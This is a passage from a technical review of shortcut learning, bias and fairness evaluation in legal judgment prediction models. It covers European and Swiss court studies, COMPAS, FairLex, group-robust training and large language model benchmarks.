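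The neural networks had learned these shortcuts. When Santosh and colleagues inserted "represented" into the facts of a case that had ended in a violation, the prediction flipped. When they removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the original model's macro-F1 fell from 81.2 to 51.2, close to guessing. A model trained without the numbers scored 82.7, so the numbers were not needed to reach the original score.

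The word "represented" lowers the predicted chance of a violation, but it reflects only where court staff had put a sentence. An auditor who didn't know this might conclude that hiring a lawyer hurts applicants. The respondent state (the government accused of the violation) was also a shortcut, because the mix of states differed between cases with and without a violation. Which state is accused is not a legal reason to find a violation, and this shortcut is more troubling because the state often indicates the applicant's nationality.

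### Removing the shortcuts

Santosh and colleagues corrected the model in four steps:

1. **Delete the paragraph numbers.** This needs no training.
2. **Find predictive words with small decision trees.** A decision tree sorts cases through yes-or-no questions, such as whether a word appears. The researchers allowed only three levels of questions, collected the words the tree used, deleted them and trained another tree. Repeating this exposes weaker shortcuts behind the strongest ones.
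3. **Ask an expert to sort the words.** A specialist in Strasbourg law decided which ones could play a part in legal reasoning. For the question of violation or no violation, she rejected "represented", "national", "mr", "lawyer" and four others.
4. **Train the model to hide the rejected information.** Additional networks try to work out the respondent state, the length of the text and the presence of rejected words from the main model's internal representation of a case. The main model learns to predict the outcome while making these networks fail.

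In the last step, the part of the model that reads the text minimizes

error on the outcome − λ × error of the additional networks

A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the information. To check whether the correction worked, the researchers compared the paragraphs that most influenced each prediction with those an expert had marked as relevant. For example, if the expert had marked five paragraphs, they took the model's top five and calculated what share she had marked. The table gives this agreement in percent, with macro-F1 on the same 0 to 100 scale.

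| Task | Macro-F1, original | Macro-F1, corrected | Agreement, random | Agreement, original | Agreement, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation or none | 81.2 | 81.5 | 28.2 | 29.7 | 34.5 |
| Articles alleged | 68.4 | 66.8 | 36.7 | 39.1 | 44.8 |
| Articles violated | 58.8 | 58.1 | 36.7 | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Articles violated, given the allegations | 68.2 | 69.3 | 36.7 | 41.4 | 44.9 |

On the first task, the original model had a macro-F1 of 81, although the paragraphs that most influenced it matched the expert's choices barely more often than random paragraphs did. The corrected model's paragraphs matched her choices somewhat more often and it was just as accurate, so a developer who looked only at macro-F1 could not have distinguished the two models.

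The improvement is small. On the first task, about two thirds of the corrected model's top paragraphs were still ones the expert had not marked. There were also few test cases, 25 for the first task and 50 for each of the others. The full correction produced a statistically significant gain over deleting the paragraph numbers alone on three of the four test sets. On the first task, the same expert had rejected the words and marked the paragraphs, which could favor the corrected model. But agreement also rose on the other tasks, which used markings from an earlier study.

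Experts may also disagree about which words are irrelevant. For another task, the specialist rejected "religious" because the word alone does not indicate the content of a legal rule. Another lawyer might keep it, since the convention protects freedom of religion.

None of the four steps corrected the labels, so an application that arrived too late was still marked as a case with no violation. Santosh and colleagues recommend recording outcomes in more detail, so that developers can separate inadmissible cases from those the court examined and rejected. This would remove the cause of several shortcuts at once, whereas adversarial training has to suppress each shortcut after someone finds it.

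### Replacing the lower court

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court reviews decisions by lower courts, so its facts sections usually name the court that previously decided the case. In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) replaced this name with those of other lower courts and changed nothing else. They made 1,127 edited versions of test cases in German, French and Italian. A court's name takes up about seven words in a text of 350.

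The study covered six kinds of model built on BERT. Edits that raised the predicted probability and edits that lowered it were averaged separately, and the average change was 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model and language. Some of these edits changed the predicted outcome. The table compares models trained on a single language with one trained on all three.

| Cases | Training | Macro-F1 | Approval became dismissal | Dismissal became approval |
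|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | German only | 69.1 | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| German | All three | 68.7 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| French | French only | 71.8 | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| French | All three | 70.8 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Italian | Italian only | 67.8 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Italian | All three | 70.6 | 4.9% | 4.2% |

Training on all three languages raised macro-F1 by almost three points for Italian, which had the fewest training cases. It also made the predictions much more sensitive to the name of the lower court. A developer who chose between models by macro-F1 would have picked the one that relied more on an extra-legal factor.

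Whether this reliance is an error depends on what the prediction is for. If the Federal Supreme Court often overturns one lower court's decisions, that court's name is useful to a lawyer forecasting an appeal. But the name is not a legal reason to allow an appeal, and a model that uses it as one can penalize people for where they live.

The experiment would be more informative with a control that replaces seven harmless words instead of the court's name. Almost any edit can change a neural network's prediction, and a new court name may also conflict with other locations mentioned in the text. If the control changes as many predictions as replacing the court does, the model is unstable but not specifically biased by courts. The same control is useful in tests that swap defendants' names.

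### Dates and judges in asylum cases

*When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, 2025), an asylum study cited in *The Judge Variable*, analyzed 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether the claimant received protection. The date of the hearing was the most important feature. Contextual features as a group dominated the predictions, while legal reasons contributed much less. Claimants' demographic characteristics accounted for 5.6% of total feature importance.

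*Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) also used predictive models and concluded that the political climate and the individual judge influenced decisions most.

But the Canadian ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because of how the study measured importance. If a share *p* of a set of cases ended in protection, its Gini impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 when half the claimants received protection and zero when all of them had the same outcome. Each time a tree uses a feature to split the cases, the fall in impurity is added to that feature's importance.

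A yes-or-no feature allows only one possible split, while the hearing dates of 500 cases may allow 499. With that many, one is likely to separate the outcomes fairly well by chance. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* explains how this favors variables with many possible splits even when no variable is informative. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, describe the same bias and offer a corrected measure. Dates and judges' identifiers have far more possible values than the five legal grounds for refugee status, so the bias can inflate their importance. The contextual group also contained more features than the legal one, which raises its total importance.

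Barale and colleagues also trained models on one set of features at a time, which avoids comparing importance scores:

| Features | F1 | Accuracy on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 61.6 | 73.2% |
| Claimant's characteristics | 76.7 | 73.0% |
| Dates, city, tribunal, type of hearing and judge | 80.7 | 73.4% |
| Legal ground, credibility and other explanations | 82.1 | 74.1% |
| All features | 89.8 | 79.1% |

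Here the legal reasons do slightly better than the institutional features, the reverse of their ranking by importance. No set of features on its own does much better than always predicting rejection, which would be right in 72.9% of all cases in the dataset. The F1 column is hard to interpret because the study describes these scores as macro-F1, but with two outcomes a macro-F1 can never exceed the accuracy of the same predictions.

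In a smaller sample of 592 decisions, the institutional features did predict outcomes better than the legal reasons, with an F1 of 87.4 against 83.3. However, the researchers had chosen the six judges in this sample for their unusually high or low rates of granting protection, so information that helped identify the judge was bound to predict the outcome. Three of the six had rejected every claim.

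The date may also be a proxy for lawful reasons. Protection rates ranged from 2.5% in 2000 to 40.1% in 2012, and both the law and conditions in claimants' home countries can change over such a period. Barale and colleagues say none of their methods can separate unjustified disparities from lawful discretion. Their study supports this cautious conclusion better than the claim that institutions mattered more than legal reasons.

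### What attributions and explanations can show

A feature attribution is a number measuring how much a part of the input contributed to a prediction. In a simple model like the one Watson and colleagues trained on three-word phrases, a developer can read the weight of each phrase directly. For neural networks, developers must use indirect methods. Occlusion removes a passage and measures how the prediction changes. Integrated gradients, which the 2022 Strasbourg study used, moves step by step from an empty input to the real one and adds up each word's effect.

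A high attribution score for a district or a nationality gives a developer something specific to investigate, but a low score doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. Suppose a model predicts 15 months if the text contains a southern district or a southern court, and 12 months otherwise. If a case mentions both, removing either one alone leaves the prediction at 15 months, so a method that removes one feature at a time would give both a score of zero.

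| Removed from the text | Prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 months | – |
| District | 15 months | 0 |
| Court | 15 months | 0 |
| District and court | 12 months | 3 months |

Occluding one feature at a time gives each proxy a score of zero, even though the two together add three months to the sentence. Developers should therefore remove related proxies together as well as separately.

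Comparing attributions with experts' opinions is also difficult. In the Swiss study, legal experts marked which passages of 108 cases supported or opposed the court's decision, and the researchers removed passages from those cases that were in the test set. A passage counted as supporting the prediction if removing it lowered the model's confidence, as opposing it if removing it raised confidence, and as neutral only if confidence did not change. For supporting passages, the six kinds of model had F1 scores of 15 to 27 in German and 40 to 49 in French.

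Santosh and colleagues conclude that the models align poorly with experts. Labeling each removal "supporting" or "opposing" by coin toss would score about 16 in German and 44 in French, so several models did no better than chance. But the scoring rule contributes to these results, because most removed passages were neutral and a tiny change in confidence was enough to misclassify them. Counting only changes above a set threshold would give a fairer test.

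Some models respond mainly to legal factors. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) tested a model trained on the histories of criminal cases by changing one feature at a time. Predictions were most sensitive to legally relevant features and least sensitive to protected demographic ones. For example, a high number of prior cases made the model less likely to predict release without bail. But changing a defendant's race to Black made the model more likely to predict a public defender and a finding of probable cause.

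This is encouraging, but the test held all other features fixed. A model that relies on people's prior cases will still reproduce the effects of unequal policing on their records. The direct effect of race could then be small while the gap between groups remains large.

Many language models also write reasons for their predictions. Watson and colleagues endorse the view that these reasons are more valuable than the prediction itself. A lawyer can check whether the reasons are legally sound, which is useful whatever produced the prediction. But a reason can be legally sound even if the model didn't rely on it. Judges rarely admit to extra-legal influences in their judgments, so a model that learns to write like a judge has few examples of such admissions to learn from.

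A developer can test an explanation by changing the suspected feature. If changing only the district raises the predicted term from 12 to 15 months, and both explanations cite only the stolen sum and the confession, then they have left out the district's effect on the prediction. An unchanged prediction would not prove the explanation complete, because the court's name might still be in the text and indicate the original district.

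### Causal methods

Researchers have also tried to build models that use only the causes of a court's decision and ignore features that merely occur alongside them. Liang, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction*, cite earlier work in which changes to punctuation alone altered the predictions of leading models. Their own method has four stages:

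1. An algorithm picks out keywords from the case facts. A language model keeps those that matter for the charge and discards names of people, places and dates.
2. A second algorithm looks for causal links between the remaining factors and the charges. Where the data leave the direction of a link open, the language model judges which is more plausible. The method forbids links from a charge to a fact.
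3. The researchers generate several possible causal graphs and estimate the strength of each link by comparing similar cases with and without the factor.
4. They train a neural network to pay more attention to words with strong causal links to the charge.

On five sets of easily confused charges from CAIL2018, such as fraud and extortion, the method was 89.3% accurate, compared with 88.5% for BERT. Removing the causal guidance of attention lowered its accuracy to 86.2%.

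Liang and colleagues did not test the method on any sensitive attribute. They checked the causal estimates in three ways. The estimates barely changed when they added a random variable to the graph or used only part of the data, and a factor's estimated effect fell almost to zero when they replaced it with random noise. They conclude that the method filters out spurious correlations. But a proxy such as the southern district could pass all three checks because, unlike random noise, it is correlated with longer sentences in the record.

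Discarding names and places removes the most obvious proxies from the causal graph, which should help, but the neural network still takes the full case description as input. Training is designed to reduce the attention it gives to names in the final step, but by then it has already mixed information from each word into its representations of the others. Someone would have to measure how much information about the defendant's group remains.

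The graph can also depend on the choice of algorithm. *Can Causal Discovery Algorithms Help in Generating Legal Arguments?* (2026) applied several algorithms to 150 homicide cases, which its researchers had annotated with 17 legal concepts. Each algorithm found a different set of causal relationships. The study suggests having legal experts refine the results.

Causal analysis can separate influence from coincidence, but even a perfect causal method would leave the main problem unsolved. If courts gave members of B three extra months because they belonged to B, then group membership caused part of the sentence, and the method would correctly include it among the causes. Someone with legal knowledge would still have to decide which influences are permissible.

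Developers can test such methods without data on sensitive attributes by planting a disparity of known size, much as Wang and colleagues did to check their virtual judges. For example, developers could randomly divide real cases into two invented groups, add three months to every prison term in one group, and insert a district name that matches the group 80% of the time. An ordinary model that fully learns the pattern should reproduce about 36% of the planted gap. If the causal model reproduces as much, it has not removed the proxy's effect.

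## Comparing errors and outcomes across groups

To find out how a model's predictions differ between groups of people, a developer runs it on many cases, sorts the cases by a sensitive attribute and compares the results. Knowing which features the model relies on is not enough. Several standards exist for this comparison, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, mainly because most of them treat the recorded outcome as correct.

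### Four standards

Suppose a model predicts prison or no prison for defendants from groups A and B. In the table, P stands for a share of people or a probability.

| Standard | What must be equal for A and B | What it assumes about the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Performance parity | Accuracy or macro-F1 | The court decided correctly, and both groups' cases are equally predictable |
| Demographic parity | P(model predicts prison) | Nothing, because it does not use them |
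| Equalized odds | P(model predicts prison, given that the court jailed the person) and P(model predicts prison, given that the court did not) | The court jailed the right people |
| Calibration | P(court jailed the person, given a predicted probability of *s*), for every *s* | The court's rate of jailing people is what the probability should express |

Equalized odds compares true positive rates and false positive rates across groups. Calibration compares the model's predicted probabilities with court outcomes. If a calibrated model gives 100 people in each group a 70% chance of prison, the court will have jailed about 70 in each.

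Even standards that use the same labels can give conflicting results. Suppose a model correctly predicts 80% of successful appeals and wrongly predicts success for 20% of failed ones, in both group A and group B. It meets equalized odds, and its accuracy is 80% for both groups. If half of A's appeals succeed, its macro-F1 for A is 0.80. If only a tenth of B's succeed, most of its predictions of success for B are wrong, and its macro-F1 for B is 0.66. This 14-point gap comes entirely from the difference in how often each group wins.

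### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known conflict between these standards concerns COMPAS, a tool sold by Northpointe that scores how likely a defendant is to offend again. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. ProPublica counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

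| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended, according to arrest records | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, among people who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among people who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among people rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because it overestimated risk more often for Black defendants and underestimated it more often for white defendants. Northpointe pointed to the last row, where a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups, a standard known as predictive parity. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges who use the tool, but that defendants wrongly classified as future criminals would see it differently.

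Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were asking for things that could not both be true. For any group,

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here *p* is the share of the group that reoffended, and PPV is the share of people rated higher risk who reoffended. Suppose the tool had a PPV of 61% and a false negative rate of 37% for both groups. Given the recorded rates of reoffending, its false positive rate would be 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. To equalize the false positive rates, the developer would have to let the PPV or the false negative rate differ between the groups.

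Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for calibration in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Unless the groups have equal recorded rates of reoffending or the prediction is perfect, a calibrated score will have different averages across groups among people who reoffend, among those who don't, or both.

The exception for perfect prediction hardly matters for risk scores, because nobody can predict crime perfectly. It matters more in legal judgment prediction, where the label is the court's decision. A model that reproduced every decision would satisfy calibration, equalized odds and performance parity all at once, however badly the courts had treated one of the groups.

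The COMPAS figures also depended on how ProPublica built its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error that had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the PPV but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which are calculated separately for people who didn't reoffend and people who did. Developers who balance the outcomes in a test set cause the same kind of distortion, so they should compare PPV and macro-F1 only on data with the courts' real outcome rates.

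### Two groups of 100 defendants

Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 defendants, and every case in A has a counterpart in B with the same facts. If the law were properly applied, 40 people in each group would go to prison. Past judges jailed only the 40 in A, but in B they jailed their 40 counterparts and 15 others. One model reproduces these past outcomes exactly, and another applies the law correctly.

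| | Copies the record: A | Copies the record: B | Applies the law: A | Applies the law: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of prison | 40 | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Macro-F1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jailed by the court, among people predicted to stay free | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

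The model that copies the record passes performance parity, equalized odds and calibration, even though following its predictions would send 15 people in B to prison unlawfully. The model that applies the law fails all three because its predictions for those 15 people differ from the record and so count as errors, although the judges should not have jailed them.

Demographic parity reverses the ranking, since the copying model predicts prison for 40% of A and 55% of B. But the same gap would violate demographic parity even if the extra 15 people in B had used violence and the law required prison for them. A developer could also satisfy the standard by predicting prison for 15 more people in A, which would add unjust predictions in A without correcting those in B. Chouldechova sets the standard aside for risk scores because it is hard to justify there, and Kleinberg and colleagues consider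 it often neither feasible nor desirable.

*Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) describes a dilemma. A fairness metric is inappropriate if it requires groups to be equal when they actually differ, but the only available record of whether they differ may itself be unfair.

Auditors can avoid this problem by applying demographic parity only among legally similar cases. Chouldechova notes that researchers can assess any of these standards among people who share certain characteristics. In the original example, the facts match, so the 15-point gap remains. If the extra 15 people had used violence, the gap would disappear once the auditor compared violent cases with other violent cases. But adjusting for the charge or criminal record can hide unequal treatment, as it can in an audit of the court record.

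Another option is to correct the labels. Lawyers could decide a sample of cases from the facts, without seeing the group or the outcome. If their labels are right, the copying model would have a false positive rate of 0% for A and 25% for B (15 of the 60 people who should have stayed free), so it would fail equalized odds. The model that applies the law would make no errors for either group and would pass.

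Even if nobody can correct the labels, an auditor can test how much the result depends on them. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this for COMPAS by assuming that arrest records miss some reoffending. Among other things, it examines whether the disparities would disappear if white defendants had actually reoffended as often as Black defendants' records suggest. ProPublica's counts imply that the gap in false positive rates would shrink but not disappear. In that scenario, about 295 white reoffenders would have escaped arrest. Even if the tool had rated all of them low risk, the false positive rate for white defendants would rise only from 23% to 29%, compared with 45% for Black defendants.

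The same method works on the 100 defendants. An auditor who suspects that between 5 and 15 of B's prison sentences were unjustified can report that the copying model's false positive rate for B is between 10% and 25%. This range is less precise than a single number, but reporting 0% would assume that all of B's prison sentences were justified.

### What FairLex measured

Much of the research on fairness in this field uses performance parity. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) provides four datasets for testing it. Three involve judgment prediction: 11,000 Strasbourg cases labeled with the articles violated, the 85,000 Swiss appeals, and about 100,000 Chinese criminal cases, with prison terms sorted into six bands. The fourth is for classifying US Supreme Court opinions by topic. The table shows the groups with the highest and lowest macro-F1 in the first three datasets, for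 an ordinarily trained BERT-type model.

| Data | Attribute | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | Accused state | Central and Eastern Europe, 70.2 | Rest of Europe, 48.7 |
| Strasbourg | Applicant's gender | Women, 60.6 | Men, 54.4 |
| Strasbourg | Applicant's age | Over 35 and up to 65, 59.7 | 35 or under, 46.2 |
| Switzerland | Language | French, 70.6 | Italian, 65.2 |
| Switzerland | Region of origin | Eastern Switzerland, 73.6 | Federation, 63.9 |
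| Switzerland | Area of law | Penal, 83.4 | Public, 56.9 |
| China | Defendant's gender | Men, 60.3 | Women, 60.1 |
| China | Region | Beijing, 66.8 | Sichuan, 56.4 |

Some of the figures in *FairLex* conflict. For cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the text gives a gender gap of 16.2 points, but the scores in the tables differ by 6.2. The gap between groups of accused states is 21.5 points in one table, while another implies 16.6.

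To summarize the gaps, Chalkidis and colleagues use a figure called group disparity, the standard deviation of the groups' scores. With *K* groups, scores F₁ to F_K and an average of F̄,

group disparity = √{ [(F₁ − F̄)² + … + (F_K − F̄)²] / K }

With two groups, this measure is half the gap between them, so the 6.2-point gap between women and men becomes 3.1. The measure also does not show which group has the lower score, so a developer should report each group's score next to it.

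Low scores are more likely to occur because some decisions are harder to predict than because training data is lacking. The least represented group did worst for only four of the ten attributes in the benchmark, and Swiss public law has the lowest score of any area of law despite having the most training cases. Chalkidis and colleagues mention that Swiss penal law is more uniform, with fewer unusual judgments. If a court decides one group's cases erratically, a model will score badly on them, and training it on more such cases may not help.

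In China, too, a model that predicts men's and women's prison terms almost equally well may be reproducing a large difference between those terms, just as the copying model scores 100% for both groups of defendants.

Chalkidis and colleagues chose performance parity over equalized odds, which they say "often conflicts with the rule of law". The example of the 100 defendants suggests that the choice matters less than they imply, because the model that copies the record meets both standards. They do acknowledge that their labels are correct only relative to how judges interpreted the law.

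### Training a model to perform equally well

Chalkidis and colleagues also tested several group-robust training methods, which use information about groups. The simplest draws equal numbers of cases from each group. Another, Group DRO, gives more weight to whichever group the model currently performs worst on. Others penalize differences between the groups' errors, look for patterns that hold in every group, or use adversarial training to remove information about the group.

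None of them helped consistently. The table compares Group DRO with ordinary training. Each cell gives the average macro-F1 across groups, the group disparity and the score of the worst-off group.

| Data and attribute | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg, accused state | 53.2; 8.3; 44.9 | 55.0; 5.2; 49.8 |
| Strasbourg, gender | 57.5; 3.1; 54.4 | 56.3; 1.9; 55.0 |
| Strasbourg, age | 54.1; 5.9; 46.2 | 52.6; 6.2; 44.3 |
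| Switzerland, language | 67.8; 2.1; 65.0 | 70.5; 0.6; 69.9 |
| Switzerland, region | 69.7; 2.9; 63.9 | 67.7; 4.2; 60.2 |
| Switzerland, area of law | 69.4; 9.6; 56.9 | 57.5; 5.6; 52.6 |
| China, gender | 60.2; 0.6; 60.1 | 59.2; 1.3; 57.9 |
| China, region | 59.3; 3.5; 56.4 | 58.9; 3.7; 55.7 |

Group DRO raised the worst-off group's score for three attributes and lowered it for five. For Swiss areas of law, it reduced the disparity from 9.6 to 5.6 by lowering every group's score, including the lowest. A developer who measured only the disparity would see this as an improvement.

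Such training can do harm if the record is unfair, even when it works as intended. Suppose a developer starts with the model that applies the law to the 100 defendants in each group. Its measured error is 0% for A and 15% for B, so Group DRO would put more weight on B. The model would most surely lower B's error by learning to jail the extra 15 people.

A newer method changes how the model represents words instead of how it weights groups. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag started from the psychological theory that stereotypes vary along two dimensions, warmth and competence. They pushed apart the representations of opposite words on each dimension in LegalBERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text. They measured gaps for gender and ethnicity on Strasbourg cases, averaged over seven articles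 and five training runs.

| Gap, in percentage points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, gender | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| Demographic parity, ethnicity | 11.9 | 11.7 |
| Equalized odds, gender | 21.6 | 19.3 |
| Equalized odds, ethnicity | 18.5 | 20.3 |

El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that the method did not reduce disparities, because the changes are no larger than the variation between runs. The method also made the model's explanations less faithful to its predictions. An auditor therefore can't take a change in explanations as a sign that fairness has changed.

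The baseline gaps are harder to interpret than the lack of improvement. The labels record which articles the applicant accused the state of violating, not what the court decided. If asylum seekers allege different violations than other applicants, an accurate model will predict different articles for them, and that difference will count as a disparity under demographic parity.

### Large language models

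In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight large language models in nine areas of use and gave the most weight to areas where bias can do severe harm, including law. They used FairLex's Strasbourg cases for the legal tests. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so stronger ones have since replaced them. The table gives the average macro-F1 across groups for each attribute, followed by the group disparities.

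| Model | Average, accused state | Average, gender | Average, age | Disparity, accused state | Disparity, gender | Disparity, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.2 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 7.9 |
| Claude 4 | 58.6 | 68.4 | 61.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53.8 | 59.3 | 52.9 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 52.6 | 63.8 | 58.9 | 10.6 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 46.0 | 51.8 | 42.5 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
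| LLaMA-8B | 24.8 | 26.0 | 24.2 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| LLaMA-3B | 14.2 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| LLaMA-1B | 12.3 | 14.8 | 15.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Gender made the least difference for every model. The accused state and the applicant's age made a much larger difference, as they had for the smaller models in FairLex. With o4-mini, the results for the two groups of states were 21 points apart.

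The three LLaMA models perform worst at the task but have the smallest disparities overall, so HALF rates them the fairest in law, with scores of 0.75 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude 4 scores 0.28. Mekky and colleagues suggest that better legal reasoning may make models more sensitive to demographic attributes.

The results don't support this. A model that scores 12 out of 100 has little room for a gap between groups, and LLaMA-1B's disparity between states is larger relative to its average score (20%) than GPT-4.1's (11%). No group would be better off with a LLaMA model. GPT-4.1 scores 53.8 on the group of states where it does worse, almost twice LLaMA-8B's score of about 27 on the group where it does better. The test also compared existing cases without changing any applicant's identity, so it can't show whether a model responded to applicants' age or to other differences between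 their cases.

The models often named articles that were not among the possible answers. Mekky and colleagues dropped these predictions from the analysis, which could also hide a disparity. A lawyer using the model would still receive these predictions, so an auditor should count them for each group.

Comparisons of errors and outcomes across groups all depend on the court record. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), JudiFair, a Chinese benchmark from *LLMs on Trial* (2025), includes a measure called imbalanced inaccuracy, which compares errors across groups relative to human judgments.

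### Letting a model abstain

A model can abstain when its confidence is low and leave the case to a person, which works well on average. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes small language models that choose between fixed answers in law, medicine and other fields. When they skipped the least confident 20% of hard decisions, their accuracy on the rest was 93% to 95%, depending on model size, and above 99% when they skipped half. Law was the hardest field for two of the three models. The paper recommends setting the confidence threshold separately for each application, using labeled data from that application.

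Averages like these can conceal a difference between groups. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 people in each of two groups, A and B, and then abstains on its 20 least confident predictions in each group. If 15 of the 20 predictions it withholds for A are errors, its accuracy on A's remaining cases rises to 94%. If only 5 of the 20 it withholds for B are errors, its accuracy on B's remaining cases is 81%. The model met performance parity when it predicted every case, but no longer meets it when it abstains.

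Santosh and Chowdhury (2025), in *Fairness Beyond Performance*, looked for this problem in the FairLex datasets. They paired each correct prediction with each wrong one in the same group and calculated how often the model was more confident in the wrong one. Perfect ranking gives 0% and random confidence gives 50%. In Strasbourg cases, the rate was 10% when the accused state was in Central or Eastern Europe and 28% otherwise. It was 9% for applicants in the middle age group and 26% for those aged 35 or under. It was 10% for men and 13% for women. Abstention therefore works least well for some of the groups for whom the model is already least accurate.

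Santosh and Chowdhury also conclude that models are overconfident about well-represented groups. They base this on a different measure, the area under a curve of error against the share of cases answered. The comparison seems flawed because this area appears to grow with the number of cases. An average error rate can't exceed 100%, but their values reach 1,887 for Chinese men, who make up 92% of the training cases, compared with 151 for Chinese women, who make up 8%. By the pairwise measure, the two groups differ little, at 31% and 30%.

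Group-robust training often widened these differences in confidence, even when it narrowed the gaps in macro-F1. Equal sampling from each group did best, especially on Strasbourg cases. Santosh and Chowdhury also recommend starting from a model trained on legal text, which they say improves accuracy and reliability, particularly for underrepresented groups. With such a model, pairwise error in the Strasbourg data fell from 18% to 13% for women but rose from 23% to 26% for applicants aged 35 or under.

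How abstention works on an unfair record depends on whether the model can distinguish the groups. In the example with 100 defendants in each group, if the case descriptions don't reveal the group, the 15 people whom judges wrongly jailed in B look identical to 15 people in A who stayed free. The best prediction for all 30 is a 50% chance of prison, so a model that abstains when its confidence is low would pass exactly these cases to a person. If a name or district reveals the group, the model can predict all 30 outcomes with certainty and will never abstain. Its high confidence then reflects how consistently the courts treated the groups differently.

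Abstaining may also delay an answer for the people concerned. An auditor should therefore report how often the model abstains for each group, as well as its accuracy on the cases it answers.

### Small, unknown and overlapping groups

A gap between groups can easily be due to chance when one of them is small. For an accuracy of *a* measured on *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[*a* × (1 − *a*) / *n*]

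In the LegalBERT study, 931 of the 1,000 test documents fell in one gender group and 69 in the other. At an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is 2.6 points for the larger group and 9.4 for the smaller. Estimates of equalized odds are even less certain because they split each group again by outcome. Only 77 of the test documents concern freedom of expression, so about 5 would fall in the smaller group, and a single prediction would change that group's true positive rate by 20 points.

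El Kacemi and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out the three rarest articles and by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the test cases to see how much the gap varies. This makes the remaining figures more reliable, but there is no usable result for discrimination complaints, which fall under one of the omitted articles.

Repeating an experiment can also show how fragile a gap between groups is. Santosh and Chowdhury trained the same type of model as Chalkidis and colleagues on the same Strasbourg cases, and both studies averaged results over five runs.

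| Group | Macro-F1 in *FairLex* | Macro-F1 in *Fairness Beyond Performance* |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Women | 60.6 | 45.1 |
| 35 or under | 46.2 | 42.9 |
| Over 35 and up to 65 | 59.7 | 51.0 |
| Over 65 | 56.5 | 49.1 |
| Central and Eastern European states | 70.2 | 50.3 |
| Other states | 48.7 | 43.8 |

The gender gap reversed, from 6.2 points in women's favor to 3.1 in men's, so neither figure is a safe basis for saying that such models work better for one gender. The low scores for younger applicants and for cases against other European states deserve more attention because they appeared both times.

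Court records often omit the attribute an auditor wants to compare. Chalkidis and colleagues inferred applicants' gender from pronouns and titles, which left it unknown in 3,306 of the 9,000 Strasbourg training cases, partly because some cases have several applicants. They trained on these cases but excluded them from the group scores. Such exclusions can leave a group's overall accuracy very uncertain. If a model is right in 80% of the cases known to involve women, and gender is unknown in a third of all cases involving women, its accuracy for all women could be anywhere from 53% to 87%.

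Guessing the group from keywords can put documents in the wrong group. El Kacemi and colleagues assigned documents to groups by searching the text for gender terms and for words such as "Roma", "Kurdish" or "refugee", but a word may refer to a witness or a relative instead of the applicant. When they used software that recognizes names of ethnic groups instead, the minority group shrank from 136 documents to 59. The debiasing method failed under both definitions, but an estimate of the gap itself would depend heavily on the definition, because more than half of the documents in the minority group were no longer counted in it.

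People also belong to several groups at once, and comparing one attribute at a time can hide a disparity completely. Suppose a model predicts correctly for 90% of northern men and southern women but 70% of northern women and southern men, and all four groups are the same size. Its accuracy is then 80% for men, women, northerners and southerners.

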